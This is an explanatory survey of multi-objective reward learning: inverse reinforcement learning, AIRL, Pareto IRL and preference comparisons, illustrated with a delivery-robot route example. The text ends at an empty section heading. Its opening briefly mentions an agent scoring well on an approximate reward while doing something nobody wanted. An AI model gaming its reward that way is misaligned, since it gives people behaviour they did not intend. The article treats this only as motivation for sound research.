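# Learning multi-objective rewards from demonstrations and preference comparisons

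## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Normally an engineer writes the rule that assigns the reward, which is easy for a board game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot that scrambles eggs. The rule would have to turn raw sensor readings into a score for how well the robot scrambles, and nobody quite knows how to write such a rule. An engineer can write an approximation, but the agent may then score well on it while doing something nobody wanted.

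Reward learning estimates a reward function from what people do or say, instead of relying on a handwritten rule. Most of the data consists of demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person (the demonstrator) carries out the task, or steers the agent through it, as an example of good behaviour. In a comparison, a person (the annotator) picks the better of two attempts. Multi-objective reward learning uses such data to estimate several reward functions, one for each thing people want from the agent, and the weights that set how much each one counts.

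### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) define it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

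A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, discounted if γ is below 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With a single reward function and discounted sums, there is always at least one best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

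A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in its reward function, which returns a vector $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ with one component per objective. Returns are therefore vectors too, so "best policy" is no longer well defined. For example, suppose a delivery robot can also stop to help people in the street, and it has three possible routes. The last column is the weighted sum of packages and people, with weight $w$ on packages and $1 - w$ on people.

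| Route | Packages delivered | People helped | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6w |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 + w |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4w |

(Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, tested their complete multi-objective pipeline in a larger simulated world of this sort.)

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal. Routes A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. A route with 3 packages and 3 people would not be, because B delivers more packages and helps as many people. Pareto-optimality rules out dominated routes, but choosing among A, B and C also requires specifying how packages trade off against people helped.

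The simplest such statement is a set of weights, non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Linear scalarisation multiplies each component of the reward vector by its weight and adds the results, $r_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a)$. In the table, A beats B when 6w > 3 + w, which means w > 0.6. B beats C when 3 + w > 5 − 4w, which means w > 0.4. So C is best for weights below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.6, and A above 0.6. These switching points are called corner weights. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents at corner weights because the potential for improvement is largest there.

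A convex coverage set is a collection of policies that contains a best one for every choice of weights. Here it is A, B and C. It can be smaller than the set of Pareto-optimal policies. For example, a route D with 2 packages and 4 people would be Pareto-optimal, because no route in the table dominates it. But its score of 4 − 2w is lower than B's whenever w is above one third and lower than C's whenever w is below one half, so no weight makes it the best. Someone might still want D. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner with three sites, two of them rich in one mineral each and a poorer one that holds both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies both kinds of client, and no pair of weights expresses that preference. A robot that tosses a coin between B and C averages 2.5 packages and 4 people, which beats D, so a customer can ignore D unless they reject random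 policies or care about more than averages, such as getting a decent result on every trip.

### Why not learn a single score?

Some researchers think a reward vector is unnecessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton later defended a version of this, "reward is enough", and noted that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly to them and disputes their view that multi-objective methods are for specialised cases.

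If the weights are known and the combination is linear, the weighted sum is an ordinary reward function that a standard algorithm can optimize, as Roijers and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the objectives separate is therefore justified only when the weights are unknown or the objectives should not be combined linearly. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning the whole system every morning may be infeasible, but picking from a stored set of policies is trivial. In another example, a new train line would spoil a view, and the committee in charge cannot put a number on the view but could choose between finished plans.

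In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) also criticise how engineers build single scores in practice. The engineer guesses some penalties, trains the agent, then adjusts the penalties and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable, though it may be far from the best available. The guide cites work on a controller that had to engage a wet clutch both fast and smoothly. A combined reward gave acceptable results, but a follow-up study found better policies by trying several ways of combining the objectives. Tuning is hard partly because outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights. In the route example, raising w from 0.61 to 0.99 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 results in two more deliveries and three people abandoned.

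This tuning also lets whoever writes the code decide other people's priorities, and it hides the reasons for a robot's decisions. Hayes and colleagues describe a robot that has smashed a vase. With one score, the most it can report is that swerving would have reduced value by 3.451 units. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Finally, a robot that has stored routes A, B and C can switch between them without retraining when people change their minds.

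Not all of this supports methods that learn weights from people. The mine owner's preference supports keeping the reward as a vector, but it also counts against weighted sums, which MORAL uses. The main point that carries over to reward learning is that the weights are missing. People can show what they want and choose between outcomes long before they can state a weight like 0.55.

### One model of choice for both kinds of data

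To get from behaviour to rewards, a method needs some assumption about how people choose. The common one is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it so that it covers many kinds of feedback at once. A person faces a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and picks option c with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

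where r(c) is the return of the trajectory that c stands for. The rationality coefficient β runs from zero upwards. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect chooser. Suppose a demonstrator weighs packages and people equally, so that A, B and C score 3, 3.5 and 3. With β = 0 the demonstrator takes B a third of the time, with β = 1 about 45% of the time, with β = 5 about 86%. Near misses are common and gross blunders rare, which seems about right for a careful person, though people also err in systematic ways that the formula leaves out. Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation too: among all choosers whose average choice falls short of the best by a given amount, the Boltzmann chooser is the one with maximum entropy, roughly the one about whom the model assumes least.

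Demonstrations and comparisons then differ only in the option set. A demonstrator implicitly chooses from every trajectory that was possible. An annotator chooses from the two on the screen, and the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise contests into scores. With a reward vector and weights it reads

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)) + \exp(\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_2))}$$

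where $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the vector of returns along trajectory τ. (MORAL uses this formula with β fixed at 1.) Divide through by the numerator and only the difference between the two scores remains. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. A side effect is that adding the same constant to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can never fix the zero point of a reward.

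Real annotators do not fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted it. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, however obvious the choice, because people make mistakes at a constant rate. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, and they dropped pairs that an annotator could not compare. Dropping those pairs matters more when there are several objectives. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent an inability to choose, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who cannot choose between a fast drive and a safe one may be perfectly rational, and that the refusal shows where the objectives conflict.

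### What each kind of data adds

If the demonstrator in the robot example is perfect, knows all three routes and takes B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to two inequalities, which require B to score at least as high as A and at least as high as C. They hold exactly when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. A hundred more demonstrations on the same streets would not narrow this range, because a perfect demonstrator with any weight in it takes B every time.

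Suppose an annotator with the same priorities compares two trajectories, one with 3 packages and 1 person helped, the other with 1 package and 3 people helped. They score 1 + 2w and 3 − 2w, which are equal at w = 0.5. If the annotator prefers the first, w is above 0.5, which together with the demonstration narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.6. Both trajectories are worse than B, so a perfect demonstrator would never produce them, but comparing them still gives information about w. Whoever designs the comparison can also choose trajectories whose scores are equal at a value of w inside the range that is still uncertain, so that either answer narrows it.

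The comparison alone would not have been enough either. It leaves all values from 0.5 to 1, where the best route could be A or B. The demonstration had already shown that B was best, because the demonstrator in effect compared B with every alternative at once. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug to illustrate the general point that fewer reward functions are consistent with a demonstration than with a single comparison.

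Knowing that w is above 0.5 makes no difference on these streets, because B is the best route anyway. It would matter if the robot moved to a district with only two routes, one worth 5 packages and 2 people and the other 2 packages and 5 people. The better choice there switches at exactly w = 0.5, so a designer who had only the demonstration would have to guess which route was better.

The two kinds of data also have different weaknesses. With a demonstration, the learner has to guess which options the demonstrator was choosing among. If the demonstrator had never heard of route A, taking B shows only that w is at least 0.4, and a method that assumes they knew about A will wrongly rule out a strong preference for packages. In a comparison both options are known, but the answers are noisy when the options are close in value. An annotator with w = 0.55 and β = 1 prefers the first trajectory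 only 55% of the time, so a single answer no longer rules out part of the range of w. By Bayes' rule, it shifts the odds between w = 0.55 and w = 0.45 from even to about 1.2 to 1, and telling the two apart takes many answers. With β = 10, a single answer shifts the odds to about 7 to 1.

Comparisons also have a practical advantage over demonstrations, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce, for instance when the robot has many joints and a very non-human body. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

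### Where the ideas came from

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the field back to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, the recovery of an objective from optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) brought the idea into artificial intelligence with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They stated the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is a mild case of this ambiguity. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, which is already close to a reward vector with unknown weights. They showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering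 the expert's true reward.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced a single best estimate of the reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. One motive they gave was preference elicitation, the statistical problem of finding out what a decision-maker wants. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, explicitly treated inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation. Their demonstrator was imperfect, with a coefficient that plays the same role as β. In their experiments the inferred policies did better than the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own preferences, which a method that only copies behaviour would not be expected to do.

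Learning from comparisons developed alongside learning from demonstrations, at first on small problems with hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks, training agents for Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

The same year, Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, connected comparisons with multiple objectives. Suppose we know which events earn reward but not how much each is worth. If we count each kind of event separately, the counts form a vector and the unknown values are its weights. The route table is such a vector. We can also infer the weights from behaviour. Ikenaga and Arai, in *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, use inverse reinforcement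 learning to estimate them from a sequence of decisions, whereas earlier methods mostly questioned decision-makers or had them compare options in pairs. More recently, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, take demonstrations from experts who pursue different objectives and infer their shared constraints and individual preferences.

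### The pipeline

MORAL assembles these parts into a sequence, and the same three steps can describe a whole family of methods:

1. Several demonstrators, who may want different things, supply trajectories. Inverse reinforcement learning turns each demonstrator's trajectories into a reward function, and the reward functions together make up the reward vector.
2. An annotator compares pairs of trajectories. Starting from a prior over the weights, the system applies Bayes' rule with the Bradley-Terry model after each answer.
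3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the weighted sum of the reward functions, using the average of the current distribution over weights.

MORAL alternates between the last two steps. The partly trained policy generates the trajectories for the next comparison, and the answer changes the reward used for further training.

The route example makes the first step look easier than it is, because its table already names the objectives. A real system may see only a person moving about a street and have to infer from the movements that the goal was to help people. When the objectives are known, a demonstration narrows the range of possible weights, as B did. When they are unknown, the system has to learn the objectives from demonstrations and relies mostly on comparisons to find the weights. The annotator in step 2 can then raise or lower the weight on each learned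 reward but cannot add one that is missing from the vector.

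## How are several reward functions recovered from demonstrations?

Methods that recover several reward functions build on methods that recover one. Papers on the subject call the demonstrator an expert, even when it is a trained program. In the route example, suppose two experts steer the robot. One, the courier, cares mostly about packages and takes route A (6 packages, nobody helped). The other, the helper, cares mostly about people and takes route C (1 package, 5 people helped). Route B (4 packages, 3 people helped) is a good compromise that neither expert favours.

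### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, work with a policy's feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\boldsymbol\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \boldsymbol\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expected return is then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu(\pi)$. If the agent's feature expectations equal the expert's, its expected return also equals the expert's for every weight vector, including the true one. If the two feature expectation vectors are a distance ε apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, the agent's expected return is at most ε below the expert's.

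To match the expert, the algorithm starts from any policy and looks for the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is small. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an online essay, compares the loop to a contest between a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far and a search for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert.

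Suppose the agent starts on route C and the expert is the courier. The courier delivers 5 more packages and helps 5 fewer people, so the widest margin comes from weights in the ratio 1 to −1. Training on these weights produces route A, and the loop stops. The policy is right, but the weights wrongly imply that the courier dislikes helping people. This error hardly matters if the aim is only to copy the courier, but it matters a lot if the next step is to combine the courier's reward with someone else's.

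### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In a realistic environment, many different mixtures of trajectories have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches the expert. Let $\mathbf{f}(\tau)$ be the features summed along trajectory τ, and $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to 1, and $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\mathbf{f}(\tau) = \hat{\mathbf{f}}$. With a Lagrange multiplier η for the first condition and a vector of multipliers $\mathbf{w}$ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

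$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \eta + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\tau\mid\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau))}{Z(\mathbf{w})}$$

where $Z(\mathbf{w})$ is the sum of $\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau))$ over all possible trajectories. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the rationality coefficient β absorbed into the size of the weights, which therefore need not sum to 1. The multipliers have turned into the reward weights.

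To find them, the method maximises the log-likelihood of the N demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau_i) - \log Z(\mathbf{w})\big], \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L} = N\big(\hat{\mathbf{f}} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[\mathbf{f}]\big)$$

The gradient has this form because the derivative of log Z is the model's expected feature vector. If the expert delivers more packages than the model predicts, the weight on packages rises. The gradient is zero exactly when the model's expected features match the expert's, so maximum likelihood and feature matching have the same solution.

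Suppose the courier makes 200 trips and takes A on 141 of them, B on 52 and C on 7. The fitted weights are about 0.80 for packages and 0.20 for people. They depend mostly on the courier's mistakes, which show that C is a worse choice than B. A flawless courier, who always takes A, is harder to fit. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, and under gradient ascent they approach a ratio of 2 on packages to −3 on people, so the fitted reward again includes a false dislike of helping.

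The formula assumes that every action has a fixed outcome. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random outcomes by modelling each action given only what the expert knew at the time. An early application used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn how road features such as type and number of lanes affected their choice of route.

Z is the hardest part to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory. A computer can calculate this sum exactly for a small map but not for a robot with many joints. For such a robot, the algorithm has to estimate the model's side of the gradient by training a policy and observing its behavior. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore presents most inverse reinforcement learning as a repeated cycle of two coupled steps.

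### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this practical with neural networks. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a single step (a state and an action) and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

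$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

Only f is trainable. The other term, π(a|s), is the current policy's own probability of the action, which the algorithm fills in. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Train f by logistic regression, so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, and improve the policy on it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

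Suppose that at some junction the courier turns left on 80% of trips and the policy on 20%, and that both reach the junction equally often. A well-trained discriminator gives a left turn a probability D = 0.8 of being the courier's, so the reward is log 4, or about 1.39, for turning left and −1.39 for turning right. As the policy learns to turn left more often, both rewards move toward zero. When the policy also turns left 80% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both turns, but f equals log π, which is about −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The difference of 1.39 is the learned preference for turning left.

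The discriminator's fixed form makes this possible. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), allows a discriminator of any form. That discriminator also ends at 0.5 everywhere, but no reward can then be extracted from it.

AIRL's reward update is also close to that of maximum-entropy fitting. The gradient of the discriminator's objective is the average of (1 − D)∇f over the expert's steps minus the average of D∇f over the policy's steps. Once the policy matches f, D is one half, and the gradient is half the difference between the expert's average of ∇f and the policy's. With a linear reward, ∇f is the feature vector, so this difference is the expert's average features minus the policy's, as in maximum-entropy fitting. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) contains a version of the proof for maximum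 causal entropy.

At the optimum f is the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state. This mixes what the expert wants with how the streets happen to connect, and such a reward can fail elsewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The h terms account for the value of ending up in a good position, and g is meant to represent the reward itself. If actions have fixed outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant at the optimum.

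### Why pooling the demonstrations fails

Fitting one reward to two experts' combined demonstrations can work poorly. Suppose half the demonstrations follow route A and half follow route C. Their average is 3.5 packages and 2.5 people, and an agent that matches this average does worse than route B on both counts.

When both weights are zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third and averages 3.67 packages delivered and 2.67 people helped, more of both than in the data. The gradient is therefore negative for both weights. If negative weights are not allowed, the best fit sets both to zero, as if the experts chose at random. If negative weights are allowed, the best fit penalises both deliveries and help, because A and C are each more likely than B only when both weights are negative.

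Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) found the same problem with simulated robots in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*. They mixed two experts' data in various proportions and trained standard imitation methods on each mixture. The resulting policies tended towards a weighted average of the experts' behaviour, and many were not Pareto-optimal.

### Known objectives, unknown weights

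The problem is much easier if the designers already know the objectives and can count packages and people on every trip, because then they only need to find the weights. Older methods do this by feature matching. For instance, a 2018 method by Ikenaga and Arai tries random weights, trains an agent on them from scratch and compares the agent's totals with the expert's. A later variant by Takayama and Arai replaces the random search with a multiplicative update, which cuts the weight on any objective where the agent collects more than the expert. Both methods need a full training run for every set of weights they try.

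Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent that can act on any weights and use it to produce demonstrations for a fine grid of weights. They then train a network to infer the weights from the reward totals in a demonstration, using the squared error in the weights as the loss. To make half of the simulated demonstrations imperfect, they have the agent sample among its better actions instead of always taking the best one. After this training, inferring a new person's weights takes one pass through the network.

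They tested it on a treasure-hunting task with two objectives, a road-crossing task with five and an item-collecting task with six. One of the six objectives, helping or hindering another agent, could have a negative weight. In the treasure task, every inference fell in the correct range of weights, even when half the demonstrations were imperfect. In the road-crossing task, the error was about 95% lower than with the 2018 method and 98% lower than with the multiplicative update. In the item task, it was about 75% lower than with either. The method was also 50% to 95% faster, including its own training time.

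These numbers probably make the method look better than it is. The test demonstrations came from the same kind of simulated agent as the training data, with the same share of imperfect behaviour. Each test input averaged 100 demonstrations, and no people took part. The older methods had no comparable preparation for imperfect experts.

The network can only place the weight on packages within the correct range. A flawless courier takes A whenever that weight is above 0.6, so the network cannot distinguish 0.65 from 0.95. Because it is trained with squared error, it outputs the average of the training weights that lead to A, which is 0.8 if the grid of training weights is evenly spaced, so the output depends on the grid as much as on the courier. Lu and colleagues accept this and count an inference as correct if it leads to the same policy.

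### A separate reward for each expert

If nobody has listed the objectives, one option is the first step of MORAL (Peschl et al.), which runs AIRL once on each expert's demonstrations. Each component of the reward vector then represents what one expert wants, such as the courier or the helper, rather than a separate objective such as delivering packages or helping people.

Combining rewards can work even where combining data failed. Suppose the method has recovered weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the courier, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the helper.

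| Route | Courier's reward | Helper's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| C | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

A policy trained on the average of the recovered rewards chooses B, which neither expert favoured. This works because each recovered reward correctly ranks B as an acceptable second choice, a ranking the methods infer from the experts' mistakes.

Adding separately fitted rewards can fail when each expert always chooses their favorite option. The maximum-entropy fit for a courier who always takes A weights packages and people in the ratio 2 to −3, and the fit for a helper who always takes C weights them −3 to 2. Under the sum of those two rewards, A and C score −6, while B, the compromise, ranks last with −7. If the fit does not allow negative weights, the courier's reward counts only packages and the helper's only people, so B ranks first with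 7 and the others score 6. A neural network that takes raw states as input has no named weights to restrict in this way. A designer who uses separate rewards therefore relies on the demonstrations to show how the experts rank the options they like less.

### One reward vector behind all the experts

Learning separate rewards also makes no use of what the demonstrators may have in common. The courier and the helper live in the same world and may care about the same things in different proportions, in which case their rewards are different mixtures of one shared reward vector.

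Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, approach this as a problem of splitting a matrix into two factors without negative entries. Put each expert's reward in a row. For the two experts on the three routes, one factorisation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4.8&3.8&1.8\\1.2&3.2&4.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}6&4&1\\0&3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

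The first factor holds the experts' weights and the second holds the objectives, here packages and people. But with only two experts, there is an equally exact solution in which each "objective" is one expert's whole reward and the weights are 1 and 0. The factorisation becomes informative when there are more experts than objectives, because a few shared objectives then have to account for many experts' rewards, though even then the solution may not be unique. Kishikawa and Arai demonstrated their method on a simple grid world. A follow-up, *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates rewards and weights together, with constraints on the weights, and reports better estimates than earlier methods on basic benchmarks.

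Kim and colleagues are less interested in naming the objectives than in finding the compromises. Their method, Pareto IRL, starts with two datasets from experts who each favour a different objective, and runs AIRL on each. It then learns new rewards that lie between the two. At each round, the discriminator trains on data from the previous round's policies with an extra penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log D] - \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\epsilon_j - d(\tilde r,\tilde r_j)\big)^2$$

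Here $\tilde r$ is the new reward, which replaces f in the discriminator, $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ are the previous two rewards, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The distance d is EPIC, which ignores differences between rewards that cannot change the best policy. The target distances ε₁ and ε₂ add up to the distance between the previous two rewards, so the new one must lie between them. One target is small, which keeps the new policy close to one that already works. Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the new policy can lose under a given mixture of the experts' rewards. The bound shrinks as the distances do, except for a term for the mismatch between the states the policy visits and those used to measure distance. They then train a single diffusion model on all the policies, so that a user can set the preference directly.

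The main measure is hypervolume, the area of outcomes that a set of policies equals or beats, measured from a reference point. Measured from zero packages and zero people, routes A and C alone cover an area of 5, and adding B raises it to 14. The tests used a simulated car and four simulated robot tasks, mostly trading speed against energy use, plus a car task with three objectives. The baselines were six imitation methods trained on blended data, including GAIL and AIRL. AIRL was the strongest baseline. On average, Pareto IRL's hypervolume was 16% higher than AIRL's without the diffusion model and 24% higher with it. An agent trained on the true rewards was meant as an upper limit. The full method fell 9.8% short of that agent on average and AIRL fell 26.9% short, though the full method slightly exceeded it on one task, a running robot modelled on a cheetah.

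On the cheetah task, replacing the EPIC distance with plain squared error cut the hypervolume from 4.97 to 3.37. In a driving simulator, the method used data from a "comfort" driver and a "sport" driver to produce usable styles in between. The evidence is good for simulated control tasks, but each result rests on three random seeds, and the experts were trained programs with neatly opposed priorities.

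Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, estimate a full reward vector for every expert and push the vectors to agree, which they call reward consensus. The route example shows why this helps. The courier's data show only that route A is worth 4.8 to the courier, and many pairs of package and people scores would give that value. If the weights are known and the helper shares the courier's package score x and people score y, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 4.8 for the courier and 0.2x + 0.8y = 1.2 for the helper. The only solution is x = 6 and y = 0.

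Their algorithm, Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ), builds on *IQ-Learn* (2021), a single-objective method that does without a separate discriminator. IQ-Learn trains one function, Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The reward then follows by subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)]$$

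*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (2023) explains that IQ-Learn doesn't produce a reward during training, but that one can be computed from the Q-function. MOIQ's objective adds a penalty on differences between the experts' rewards. This gives the experts nearly the same reward vector, which the system can combine with weights that no expert had. Yang and colleagues report that when every demonstration is labeled with the expert's preference, MOIQ comes close to expert performance and beats stronger benchmark methods. They also report that it stays competitive when labels are few and noisy. In tests by Kim and colleagues, ordinary IQ-Learn had a lower hypervolume than AIRL on all six tasks, but it was trained on blended data, which MOIQ is designed to avoid.

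### Shared constraints and unlabelled demonstrations

The methods differ in how much they must know about who gave which demonstration.

| Method | Known beforehand | Who gave which demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The objectives | Needed, to average each person's totals |
| One AIRL run per expert | No objectives or weights | Needed |
| Kishikawa and Arai | The number of objectives | Needed, for the rows of the matrix |
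| Kim and colleagues | That each expert favours a different objective | Needed |
| Yang and colleagues | The preferences behind some demonstrations | Partly; a network predicts missing preferences |
| Shah and colleagues | The features and the number of expert types | Not needed |

Shah and colleagues can do without labels because their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), sorts the trajectories itself. It assumes K types of expert, each with its own weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ and share $p_k$ of the data, and a set C of forbidden states that all of them avoid. It maximises

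$$\sum_i \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau_i))}{Z(C,\mathbf{w}_k)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \text{ avoids } C]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the trajectory avoids C and 0 otherwise. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a hidden label on each trajectory. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the weights. With the courier and the helper from the table of recovered rewards, equally common in the data, a trip along A belongs to the courier with probability 95%, while a trip along B could equally well be either's. Each trajectory then contributes to each type's gradient in proportion to these probabilities.

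After refitting, MOCI looks for constraints. It tries forbidding each state that no expert visited, keeps the constraint that raises the likelihood of the data most, and repeats until the gain falls below a threshold. Suppose a fourth route, through a park, would deliver 8 packages and help 4 people, but neither expert takes it. The courier would be expected to take A on only 8% of trips if the park is open, but on 71% if it is closed. Forbidding the park makes the data far more likely, so MOCI adds that constraint.

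Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with two types of expert, one that likes grass and one that likes rocks. Neither type may enter water, and each provided 10 trajectories. They compared MOCI with two methods that assume a single type of expert, maximum likelihood constraint inference (MLCI) and inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 for MLCI and 0.36 for ICRL. MOCI took more than twice as long as MLCI but about a thirteenth as long as ICRL. It also recovered each type's main preference.

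However, sorting the experts seems to explain little of that advantage. When Shah and colleagues set MOCI to assume one type of expert, the constraint error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, against 0.0233 with two types, a small difference compared with the spread between runs. Adding the second type raised the average log-likelihood per trajectory only from −203.73 to −203.70, though they report the improvement as statistically significant. The test therefore supports the constraint search more than the separation of experts.

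MOCI also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no trajectory crossed them. In larger grids, 20 trajectories cover less of the grid, and the rate of false constraints rose slightly. If the threshold is too low, the method also marks tiles as forbidden that the experts merely disliked. MOCI still requires someone to choose K, the number of types. With too few types, it merges different people into one distorted reward, which is the original pooling problem on a smaller scale.

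## How can demonstrations and comparisons be combined in one reward estimate?

Maximum-entropy fitting, AIRL and the methods built on them learn only from demonstrations, which leave gaps that comparisons can fill. Most methods that use both kinds of data estimate a single reward instead of a reward vector. Some of them estimate weights on known features, such as packages and people, so they find the trade-off between objectives. Others train a neural network that outputs a single number, so changing the trade-off requires retraining.

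### Multiplying the likelihoods

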